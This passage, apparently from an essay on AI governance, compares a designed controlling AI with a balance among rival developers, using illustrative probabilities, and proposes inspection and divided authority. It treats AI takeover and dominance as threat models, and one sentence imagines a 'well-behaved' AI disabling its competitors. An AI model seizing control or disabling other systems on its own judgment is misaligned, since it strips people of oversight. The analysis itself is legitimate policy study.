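If dominance is likely, comparing a designed controller with a lasting balance among rivals is misleading. Suppose the designed controller would end in disaster with probability *x*. Without one, there is a probability *D* that some developer or state comes to dominate anyway. That accidental enforcer ends in disaster with probability *y*, and an order that stays divided does so with probability *z*. Building the controller is safer if

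*x* < *Dy* + (1 − *D*)*z*.

Let *y* be 50 per cent and *z* be 20 per cent, assuming the winner of a race has had little time for safety and answers to few people. If *D* is 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 23 per cent, so a designed controller with a 30 per cent risk is the worse choice. It becomes the better choice if *D* is 80 per cent, because the right-hand side rises to 44 per cent.

These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on *D*, which nobody can estimate well. People can also change *D*. Limits on computing power, better defences and agreements to unite against a bid for dominance would lower it. An attempt to design a controller could raise it, if rivals raced to seize the controller or to finish before it existed. Beren notes that many safeguards that would stop a dangerous AI system from taking over would also stop a well-behaved one from disabling its dangerous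 competitors.

Rivals who cannot agree to build an enforcer might still agree on limits for any future winner. While none of them knows who will lead, each has some reason to want the leader to accept outside inspection, share the benefits with everyone else, and not overthrow other governments. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce once somebody had won. It would be more reliable if governments built inspectors' access and a division of authority into the AI projects while several governments were still strong enough to insist on it.
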